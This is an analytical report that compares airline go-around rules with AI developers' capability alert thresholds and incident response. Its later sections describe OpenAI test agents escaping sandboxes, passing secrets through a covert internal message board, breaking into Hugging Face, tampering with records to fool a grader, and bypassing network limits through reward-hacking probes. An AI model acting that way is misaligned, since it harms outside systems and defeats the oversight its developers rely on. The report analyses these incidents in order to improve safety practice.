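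Managers also give pilots little feedback. Curtis told the Flight Safety Foundation that pilots see "no disincentive" because they hear nothing, good or bad, when they break the rule. Punishment seems to matter less. About half of the pilots said that their company reprimanded crews for unstable approaches, with no significant difference between those who landed and those who went around. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew.

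Many managers did not know there was a problem. Of the 128 surveyed, 91% worked for an airline with flight data monitoring, but only 45% said they knew their company's compliance rate. Those who gave a rate from their flight data put it at 44% on average. Most of their figures were probably far too high, though some may have been right, since a couple of airlines privately told the researchers that their compliance was close to 100%.

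### Whether the rule is too strict

Most airlines require a go-around if the aircraft fails to meet even one condition for a stable approach. Yet many set their monitoring software to report an approach only if it fails more than one, and a shared US programme counts only those that fail more than two. Blajev and Curtis ask why pilots should worry about a small deviation if their managers don't want to hear about it. They argue that landing from unstable approaches has become normal, and that the habit extends to dangerous approaches.

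Crews can correct many unstable approaches in time. An airliner on a normal descent path with its wheels and flaps down slows by about 15 knots and descends about 300 feet for every nautical mile it flies. If it passes 1,000 feet at 165 knots, it can slow to its landing speed of 140 knots by 500 feet. Pilots in the survey thought they should be on the correct path by about 800 feet but could still correct speed and descent rate down to about 500 feet.

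Blajev and Curtis therefore proposed new gates, subject to trials:

| Height above ground | Guidance from 2000 | 2017 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Go around if unstable in cloud or poor visibility | Wheels and flaps should be set; otherwise continue only if the aircraft can be stable by 500 feet |
| 500 feet | Go around if unstable in any weather | Aircraft should be fully stable; otherwise continue only if it can be stable by 300 feet |
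| 300 feet | Go around if unstable | Go around if unstable |

Under the proposal, the two higher gates become action levels where the crew corrects an unstable approach, and only the lowest gate always requires a go-around. The pilot who is not flying states the aircraft's condition aloud at every gate and repeats any warning until the crew fixes the problem. If that pilot speaks only when something is wrong, silence could mean that all is well or that nobody noticed a problem. Curtis (2017) also asked ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, to require airlines to track compliance and set targets for it.

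A lower gate leaves less height for the go-around. Blajev and Curtis calculated the height lost in a bad case, in which an aircraft is sinking at 1,500 feet a minute, twice the normal rate, with its engines idling. If the engines take eight seconds to respond and the descent doesn't slow in the meantime, the aircraft loses 200 feet, so a 300-foot gate leaves 100 feet to spare. Less pessimistic methods give a loss of 64 to 100 feet.

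Lowering the gate can also improve the compliance figure even if crews fly the same way. Suppose that 40 approaches in 1,000 are unstable at 500 feet, crews correct 30 of them by 300 feet, and one of the other ten ends in a go-around. Compliance is 2.5% with the gate at 500 feet and 10% with it at 300. A fairer test of the new rule is whether fewer aircraft land unstable.

### The risks of going around

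Smith (2018), in *Go Around Decision-Making & Execution Project*, says the industry wants crews to obey the rule but does not want a go-around for every unstable approach. In data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around once per 340 approaches. If crews always obeyed the old rule, there would be about 14 times as many go-arounds. A short-haul pilot who now goes around once or twice a year would do so once or twice a month, and air traffic controllers would have to fit those aircraft back into the queue.

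Pilots rarely fly go-arounds and sometimes fly them badly. About one go-around report in ten records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. In December 2023, a Boeing 737 crew going around at London Stansted climbed 1,000 feet too high, according to *Stabilised Approach*. They descended at almost 9,000 feet a minute and recovered 1,740 feet above the ground as a "pull up" warning sounded. An Emirates jet crashed at Dubai in 2016 while attempting a go-around, and *Probe into 2016 Emirates crash in Dubai shows pilot error* reports that its crew had not monitored their instruments effectively.

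A go-around from a mildly unstable approach may therefore be more dangerous than landing. On the rough estimate above, going around every time would reduce accidents only if fewer than about one go-around in 240,000 ended in an accident. The case for going around is stronger after a severely unstable approach to a short, wet runway, where landing is much riskier than average. This is a good argument for a narrower rule, but not for leaving the decision to the last moment. In 64 go-arounds that Blajev and Curtis reviewed from published investigations, crews had delayed the decision in 39% of the high-risk cases but only 8% of the moderate-risk ones. Go-arounds might also become safer if crews flew more of them, because they would have more practice.

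### Airlines that changed their procedures

Until 2015, the monitoring pilot at Porter Airlines, a Canadian carrier, checked the aircraft silently at 500 feet and could say only "go around". Gronlund explains in *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes* that this pilot must now say "stable" or name the deviation at both 500 and 100 feet. The airline also promised not to blame crews for going around. Go-arounds rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights. According to the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore's workshop flyer *To Go-Around or Not to Go-Around*, go-arounds from unstable approaches doubled while unnecessary ones fell.

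This is encouraging, but the new rate is still low. If about 4% of Porter's approaches were unstable at 500 feet, crews abandoned at most one in 23 of them. Compliance with the new procedure may be much higher than that, because the procedure lets crews correct an unstable approach below 500 feet instead of abandoning it.

Air Canada adopted a version of the Foundation's proposal around 2020. It kept its goals at 1,000 and 500 feet but lowered the height at which a crew on an unstable approach must go around to 200 feet. Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* reports that the airline's rate of landings from unstable approaches fell by about two-thirds, from 1.10 in 2019 to 0.36. Part of this drop may come from the new definition, but the rate of excessive speed at landing, which does not depend on the go-around height, also fell, from 1.58 to 0.31. Crews therefore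 seem to be flying better approaches, although the change coincided with the pandemic and there was no comparison group.

The airline also replaced its fixed touchdown limit with one based on how much runway the aircraft needs, up to 4,000 feet from the start of the runway. Between 2021 and 2023, 153 aircraft touched down beyond 3,000 feet, but only two of them landed beyond the new limit. The airline calls this a 99% reduction in exposure to go-arounds, but the reduction comes from changing the limit rather than from any change in how aircraft landed. The new limit is sensible if the other 151 aircraft had plenty of runway left.

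Emirates put more effort into oversight from June 2013 to May 2015, setting compliance targets and investigating every unstable approach that continued to a landing, according to Smith. Blajev and Curtis think automatic cockpit warnings could do even more, because a junior pilot may hesitate to challenge a captain. One existing system announces "unstable, unstable" between 450 and 300 feet. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) had several airline pilots try a digital approach assistant in a simulator and found that it improved safety, especially compliance with the go-around rule. It is harder to test in a simulator whether the assistant would still improve safety on routine flights, after hundreds of warnings had ended in normal landings.

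## Alert thresholds in tests of AI capabilities

AI developers test new models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. They measure these abilities only at intervals, and models can improve a lot in between. Google DeepMind therefore sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. A Gemini model first reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks in 2025, and in each of its next three reports on its leading models, Google found that the threshold had been reached again.

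### How the tests work

Cyber tests usually consist of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated computer system and retrieve hidden information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a typical set-up, where the model can run commands and scripts, search the web and revise its plan. Google gives it between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. Cybersecurity experts then review the results and judge whether the model has reached the critical level.

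Counting the best of many attempts makes the test more sensitive. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would solve a challenge 18% of the time with 10 attempts, 64% with 50 and 98% with 200. Repeated attempts make an alarm more likely because a single success counts towards it, whereas repeating the leak tests at Three Mile Island made an alarm less likely. But two models' scores are comparable only if the models had similar numbers of attempts.

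Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's rules for severe risks, requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the model, Google first checks whether capabilities have risen enough to need another. A model could therefore pass a critical level during development before anyone has measured it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a "safety buffer" meant to prevent this. If a model is below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level.

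The size of the buffer should depend on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. A score that doubles that fast rises by 68% in six months, so with six-monthly tests the alert threshold could be no higher than 59% of the critical level. Testing every three months would allow a threshold of 77%. If the doubling time fell to four months, six-monthly tests would require a threshold of 35% or lower.

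This calculation needs a critical level expressed as a score, but a model reaches Google's cyber level when it gives enough help with major cyber attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Experts have to judge how success on a set of challenges relates to that harm, so the size of the buffer also depends on their judgement.

### Google's three kinds of threshold

Google calls the tests "early warning evaluations". Version 3.1 of the framework attaches different consequences to three kinds of threshold:

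| Threshold | What it marks | What Google does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A model may reach a critical level before the next assessment | Assesses how close the model is, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan |
| Tracked capability level | Significant risks that may appear below the critical level | Applies mitigations in proportion to the risk and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
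| Critical capability level | A heightened risk of severe harm if there are no mitigations | Protects the model against theft, reduces the risk from its use and supports this with a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable |

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for AI research and misalignment, where the model itself may act against its developers' intentions. It has no tracked level for cyber attacks. The second version, from February 2025, already had early warning evaluations, alert thresholds and response plans. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that version 3 redefined the critical levels in September 2025 and added one for harmful manipulation, and that version 3.1 introduced the tracked levels in April 2026.

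In the terms used for other industries, the alert threshold is an action level and the critical level is a limit, but reaching this limit does not stop the model's development. For cyber attacks and other misuse, Google must reduce the risk from the model's use before releasing it externally. Until then, it can keep developing the model and using it internally without reducing that risk, if it judges the model's security adequate.

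Google may also accept more risk from a release if other companies' public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. A single release adds little danger if equivalent tools are already available, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would in effect set the limit for all of them.

The response to an alert is only partly fixed in advance. Google has promised to analyse the risk and make a plan, and expects most plans to focus on mitigations, but it chooses the measures after the alert. Operators at a reactor with a fast-growing tube leak had much less discretion, because they had to start shutting down the reactor before they notified management.

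### The cyber alert from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold. Google launched it in late March 2025 without a safety report, and Fortune (2025) reported critics' view that this broke commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google's later reports give these results for its main cyber test, which includes 12 hard challenges at the level of an experienced professional:

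| Model | Hard challenges solved | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 4 of 12 | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12 | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Not given in the model card | Reached | Not reached |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that the company had responded to the cyber alert with mitigations and more frequent testing, but does not describe the mitigations in any detail. Deep Think had also reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and Google said more about its response there, describing measures to block dangerous answers, automated and human review of usage, and the closing of abusive accounts. An internal council reviewed a safety case before the launch.

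The scores are not strictly comparable. Since its first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had made a few of the challenges more realistic, which also made them harder and lowered the scores of older models. The November report lists 6 of the 12 hard challenges as solved by the Gemini 2.5 models, although the August card listed only 4 for Deep Think. Different challenges or more attempts could explain the difference. The increase from 6 to 11 is probably the fairer measure of progress, and it is still large.

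Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 challenges, two of them through shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted them. This was the cautious choice, since excluding them would have lowered the score to 9.

A score of 11 out of 12 left the test little room to measure further improvement. Google had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks, from finding a way in to moving through the network. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, which was Google's main published evidence that the model was below the critical level. This evidence is useful but limited by the small number of challenges. If they were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model that failed all 13 could still succeed at up to about 21% of such attacks, at 95% confidence.

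Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, according to its model card, and Google tested it further because of the earlier alerts. But the card gives no scores for either set of challenges, so readers cannot tell how many of the 13 harder ones the model solved, if any. Scores matter more once a model has passed the alert threshold, because every stronger model would also be labelled "reached". Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro widely, including in its consumer app.

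Google DeepMind's reporting on Gemini 4 is much fuller. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on threat models, outside testing and how well the model's safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi says the report is 217 pages long and quotes its main finding, that Google cannot rule out that the model, without mitigations, is "approaching" the critical cyber level. Google also cannot rule this out for the CBRN level for biological information or the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to evade human oversight.

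"Approaching" is ambiguous here, because a model that may be approaching the critical level could have just passed the alert threshold or could be nearly at the critical level. In 2025 Google had a category for models when it could not rule out that they were *at* a critical level, and it promised to treat them accordingly.

Google was more careful with the release of Gemini 4 Argon, which it introduced on 30 September 2026 but at first limited to trusted cyber defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed about four weeks later with similar restrictions, by which time Argon was available in the Gemini app, as Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reported. With its guardrails switched off, Carbon scored 88.2% on an outside test of finding flaws in real software, according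 to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026).

About a year and a half passed between the release of the first model to reach the alert threshold and Google's statement that a model might be approaching the critical level. That is a long lead time compared with those in coal mines or reactors. Google used some of it to build harder tests and add mitigations. It is unclear whether the alert caused the restricted release of Argon, because by then Google was also taking part in a US government process for pre-release access to models, and Anthropic had already faced a dispute over the rollout of its own cyber-capable models.

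### Moving the threshold after an alert

The framework lets Google respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold so that the buffer "remains appropriate", if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level. Google may also adjust thresholds if models are improving too fast for the existing buffer, which would normally mean lowering them.

There is a good case for letting developers adjust their alert thresholds. Nobody has much experience of setting them, and the first cyber threshold seems to have been too low. It was meant to signal that a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment, but in each of its next three reports Google concluded that the level had not been reached. An alarm that is always on gives no new information and can cause alarm fatigue. Makers of sterile medicines also set their alert levels from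 their own trend data.

The right alert threshold depends on how fast models improve as well as the distance to the critical level. Suppose experts could measure capability on a scale where the critical level is 100, and models gain 15 points between assessments. A threshold of 50 would trigger an alert several assessments early, and 85 would be enough. But if Google raised the threshold to 85 and the next model gained 25 points, a model scoring 105 could follow one scoring 80 without an earlier alert.

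The danger is that a company can respond to a warning by changing the threshold. The people who decide that a model is still far from the critical level work for the company that wants to release it, and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, point out that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken safety cases that developers write for themselves. Their outside review of Google's case that a model was incapable of scheming against its developers raised substantive new concerns that affected how far the argument applied. The same biases could easily affect a decision about a threshold.

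Raising the threshold a little after each alert could also unintentionally disable the alarm, as a moving baseline can on a control chart.

The CBRN results show how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a change. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in August 2025. Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but did so after further analysis. In September Google redefined the critical level. The old definition covered significant help for a "low-resourced actor" that substantially increased the ability to cause mass casualties. The new one covers help for low to medium-resourced actors that would cause additional expected harm at severe scale. In November Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold under the new framework, even though it did notably better than Deep Think on one biology benchmark and about as well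 on a test of virology troubleshooting.

Google says the new definition is better calibrated to real-world harm. Its conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro had some support, because outside testers found that the model saved time for technically trained users but gave others little help and sometimes hindered them. Google also kept its mitigations in place, so the new definition may have made little practical difference. But the report does not say whether Deep Think would have reached the alert threshold under the new definition. Knowing that would show how much of the change in results was due to the model and how much to the definition.

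A few rules would keep most of the benefit of updating thresholds. Google could publish the old and new thresholds with its reasons for the change, and continue to report each model's result against the old one, much as a second control chart can keep the original baseline. It could also require approval from someone outside the company to raise a threshold, but not to lower one. At present outsiders could easily miss a change, because Google states in its published cyber results that models have passed the alert threshold but does not give the threshold score.

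### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI has two main capability thresholds for cyber attacks, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only the goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and preliminary tests from the previous few days. Without waiting for confirmation, it tightened security around the model, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training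 and testing. It also made plans for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

Confirmation came 25 days later in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

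Astra may well have already passed the Critical threshold when OpenAI ran the first tests, in which case they gave no advance warning. By acting on suspicion in August, OpenAI shortened the period in which a Critical model was in use without the extra safeguards. If the later tests had cleared Astra, the decision would have caused some delay and engineering work, which seems minor compared with leaving a Critical model under weaker security for another three and a half weeks. The High threshold came closest to providing an early alarm, since OpenAI had released its first model treated as High for cyber capability in February, six months before the Astra decision.

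Google had also acted before it was certain, by applying extra CBRN safeguards when it released Deep Think. The main difference is that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical, even if the company does not plan to release it, whereas Google's requirements for reducing cyber misuse apply only to external release. OpenAI's rule makes more sense for a model that can break into computers, because such a model could do harm from inside the company if it acted without authorisation. Google's thresholds for AI research and misalignment cover part of this risk, because they also apply to high-risk internal use.

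### Whether each warning has a stated consequence

A useful way to judge any such framework is to check whether it ties each risk indicator to a stated control. OpenAI's Critical threshold does this fairly well, because reaching it requires safeguards during development, although the company decides which safeguards are sufficient. Google's critical levels come with recommended security levels and a safety case. Its alert thresholds are less closely tied to a control, since an alert can lead to new mitigations, more testing or a new threshold.

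Researchers in China published a scheme in 2025 that ties the early warning more directly to a consequence. It sets a "yellow line" below each "red line". The developer must strengthen mitigations and control the release of a model that crosses the yellow line, and must suspend development or release if the model crosses the red line. Someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed a line and how strong the mitigations must be.

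Cyber thresholds are now common across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and Meta, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member company has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The forum acknowledges that the thresholds are difficult to set and evaluate. thezvi sees a trend at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic towards "holistic" assessments, in which the company forms an overall judgement from many tests. He thinks that their decisions so far have seemed reasonable, but that this approach works only in a company with a strong safety culture, and that none of the three is willing to make firm commitments. This last criticism is a little harsh on OpenAI, whose framework had already committed it to safeguards during development before Astra existed. It does fit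 Google's alert thresholds, because Google decides what response is required only after a threshold is reached.

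## OpenAI in 2026: warning signs, alarms and training pauses

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing reached the internet without permission and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour three times in the previous seven weeks, but each time the work soon carried on. In August the company adopted a rule that when a serious alert is raised about an activity, staff should pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. When a model in training got onto the internet in September, the alert came quickly, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged it.

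### The July incident

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find flaws in software and use them to break in. The test ran in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out several safeguards that its public products have. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools.

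Some agents got stuck and looked for the answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, the agents used a shared internal service for distributing software as an unofficial message board to pass discoveries to agents working on other tasks. They reached the internet on 8 July and Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and over the next two days obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

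OpenAI did not notice the break-in for more than a week. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity in its network. On 20 July staff connected this activity with the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

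The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read hundreds of stored secrets and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### Three earlier signals

OpenAI had three earlier opportunities to act. The last column counts the days until the agents first broke into Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff saw | Who knew | What happened next | Days left |
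|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board; agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn what it meant | 46 |
| 27 June | A security alert about scanning of the internal network | Security responders, who traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | 14 |
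| 4 to 5 July | An outage of the software service, followed by signs that agents had taken administrator control of it | The security team and its leaders | Staff repaired and rebuilt the service; cyber tests resumed on 7 July | 6 |

Each group knew only part of what had happened. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but a week later the leaders of incident response did not know about it or why it mattered. They treated the outage mainly as a security fault. Their staff blocked the known weakness and removed exposed credentials, and the rebuild also happened to wipe the message board.

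The repair worked for about a day. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents regained internet access by another route, and that afternoon they set up a new message board. The research model had been in training while the first board existed, so it had probably already learned the behaviour. Like the Grosvenor mine's repairs after each methane reading, OpenAI's repair fixed the immediate fault but not its underlying cause.

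OpenAI's account mentions no rule that required staff to escalate the May sighting or to stop the test in June. The outage got a substantial response partly because somebody had to restore the service. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. This suggests that these points were unclear before.

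The decision on 27 June is easier to understand than it looks now, because network scanning is fairly natural during a hacking test and models often find unintended ways to complete their tasks. But the responders had already learned that agents were using the software service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, which was well outside the test, and stopping the test would have delayed only one set of results.

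Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI could have repaired the service and resumed testing, as it did in July. The May signal was probably the most valuable because it came while the research model was still in training. A pause then might have kept training from rewarding the behaviour and would have left more than six weeks to investigate.

Outside observers have mostly blamed OpenAI's response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. IANS Research (2026) made a similar judgement in its title, *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though its technical report uses the softer "could have". Neither wording goes as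 far as Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

There is little independent evidence about who knew what in May. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it did not include the first sighting.

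Nolan (2026) reports another warning from earlier in the year, when a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site in events that closely resembled those of July. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, but the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Constantin adds that Europe's rules may not cover the research model behind the July incident. So even serious events like these may not be reportable breaches.

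OpenAI did act on a similar warning in at least one other case. In July OpenAI described an internal model that kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox in situations where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. The company paused access to that model.

### Trends that OpenAI found afterwards

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' work, including their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It found that two kinds of behaviour had become more common in one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

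One was probing out of bounds, for example by searching for hidden files, inspecting network settings or testing the limits of the tools provided. Agents did this especially when the intended tools were missing or broken. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, so when probing led to a completed task, the model became more likely to probe again. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend.

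The other was serious unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data. Its rate rose sharply during the run, but the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, so anyone tracking only the total would have missed the change. OpenAI describes such cases as rare and had to enlarge the scale of its graph to show the increase.

These trends look like good leading indicators, but OpenAI found them after the incident, when it knew which behaviours to look for and had used the investigation's findings to make its monitor better at recognising them. The monitors used in May and June might have picked up a weaker trend or none. A team watching dozens of metrics during a training run would also have seen others rise for harmless reasons. Still, the link between these trends and the incident is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the agents' behaviour in July was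 much like what training had been rewarding.

Whether a model had solved a task before was a simpler indicator, and staff could have checked it without reading any reasoning. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Staff could have watched the longest attempts at unsolved tasks most closely, or cut them short. Removing all the very hard tasks, however, would have left a test that did not measure the most capable models well.

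### Replaying the incident through newer monitors

OpenAI already monitored many of its main training runs before July, but its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on the ExploitGym tests. In August it reported that the system it had since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. By October it had more precise timing from a replay of the recorded activity, in which the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

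The two figures depend on what counts as an escape. Agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. If "more than 30 hours" means between 30 and 40, the replayed alert came on 9 July. But agents had already opened an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, so the replay seems to treat a later and more serious event as the escape. If opening the website counts, the alert would have been more than a day late.

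The replay is also an easy test because OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail. EPRI's check of its rule for steam-generator leaks had the same weakness. Replaying one incident also doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, since a monitor that raised an alert on every run would have passed with an even longer lead time. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that the replay was the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation.

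A better test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen, mixed with many ordinary runs. It would measure how many incidents the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

Even a perfect monitor would only have given OpenAI another alert. The alert on 27 June came 14 days before the break-in, about ten times the lead time in the replay, and staff still let the test continue. The replay shows that missing coverage was a real problem in July, but not that anyone would have stopped the agents if they had been alerted.

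The monitors also rely partly on models writing down what they intend to do. Research at other companies, including Anthropic, has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company designs its training to make hidden intentions less likely. In July the agents described their plans very openly in their reasoning. Some tried to erase or alter their own records to fool the automated grader, but none of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors read. The separation between the agents' own records and those logs is worth protecting, since operators at Three Mile Island could alter the reading itself.

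### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets out the new procedure:

1. Automated monitors examine the model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, with more powerful systems checking whatever the simpler ones flag.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors bring up concerning activity.
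3. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
4. If those teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The rule covers training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, which OpenAI had just decided might have critical cyber capabilities, monitoring covers all tool use.

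Under this rule, responders pause the test when they are uncertain, whereas in June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Responders also have to decide only whether the alert is *false*, which is a narrower question than whether the activity is dangerous. On 27 June they had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule, had it existed and covered that alert, would have required a pause even if they thought the activity was harmless. On 19 July, a pause by 12:33 would have come about two hours before agents began reading the stored secrets.

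It is less clear that the rule would have covered all the earlier signals. The June and July alerts came from ordinary security tools, and a team noticed the May signal by chance. OpenAI's planned escalation procedure, which the company was still developing in August, is meant to cover signals that employees notice as well as alerts from monitors, with set responses for each level of severity.

Thirty minutes is a fairly long time for these models. On 11 July, credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after confidential data was first exposed at Hugging Face. The wait for a check adds to the delay. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that in the main training runs an AI reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn, or when the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If the wait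 for the next check, the alert and the assessment each took 30 minutes, the total delay would be 90 minutes. The rule therefore needs monitors that catch an early step, well before the model reaches anyone else's systems.

The rule could also wear people down. Suppose the teams receive 20 top-priority alerts a month, 19 of them false, and can clear four in five of the false ones in time to avoid a pause. They would still pause about four activities a month unnecessarily. That seems acceptable, but the researchers whose work stops may resent the pauses, and they help judge the alerts. Nurses and pilots have similar reasons to delay a response that usually isn't needed.

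### The alert of 20 September

About a month after OpenAI announced the rule, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent about 20 questions to another company's public chatbot, including one about the capital of France.

The monitoring worked well, but the response stalled. Business Today reports that the system flagged the activity within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), staff expected the run to stop automatically, and when it did not, they were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged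 the alert.

| | Time after the agent reached the internet |
|---|---|
| Alert | Up to 15 minutes |
| Reviewer acknowledges the alert | Up to 18 minutes |
| Latest pause under the 30-minute rule | About 45 minutes |
| Run stops | About 2 hours 50 minutes |

Reaching the live internet from a closed environment is surely the kind of event the rule was written for, and nobody could have shown that this alert was false. Yet the pause came about two hours late, and nearly nine-tenths of the total time passed after a person knew.

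One likely reason is that people and software shared the job of stopping the run. Either can stop it alone, but a person who expects the software to act has a reason to wait. In August OpenAI was working on a system to end tests if paged staff did not respond. If the automatic stop in September worked that way, acknowledging the alert could have prevented the stop from triggering. Developers who pre-commit to a response should specify who must stop the run if the automatic system fails.

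The day of the week may also have mattered. 20 September was a Sunday, and the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came at weekends. If alerts were equally likely on every day of the week, all four would fall at weekends less than 1% of the time. The pattern could still be chance, and OpenAI does not give staffing as a cause. But someone on call with few colleagues around especially needs clear authority to stop a run.

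The agent did little harm, which makes the incident a useful near miss. OpenAI's safety case had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but correctly assumed that monitoring would detect it if it did. In its summary of the safety case, OpenAI did not specify how quickly anyone would act on the alert.

The September detection is stronger evidence that the monitors work than the replay is, because it happened during live training and OpenAI had not studied the incident beforehand. But it is only one case, and the monitors may have missed others. In Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*, the founder of an AI safety nonprofit called it unfortunate that OpenAI's models could still get online after the company had tightened security.

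### The August and September pauses

OpenAI also paused training more widely after each incident:

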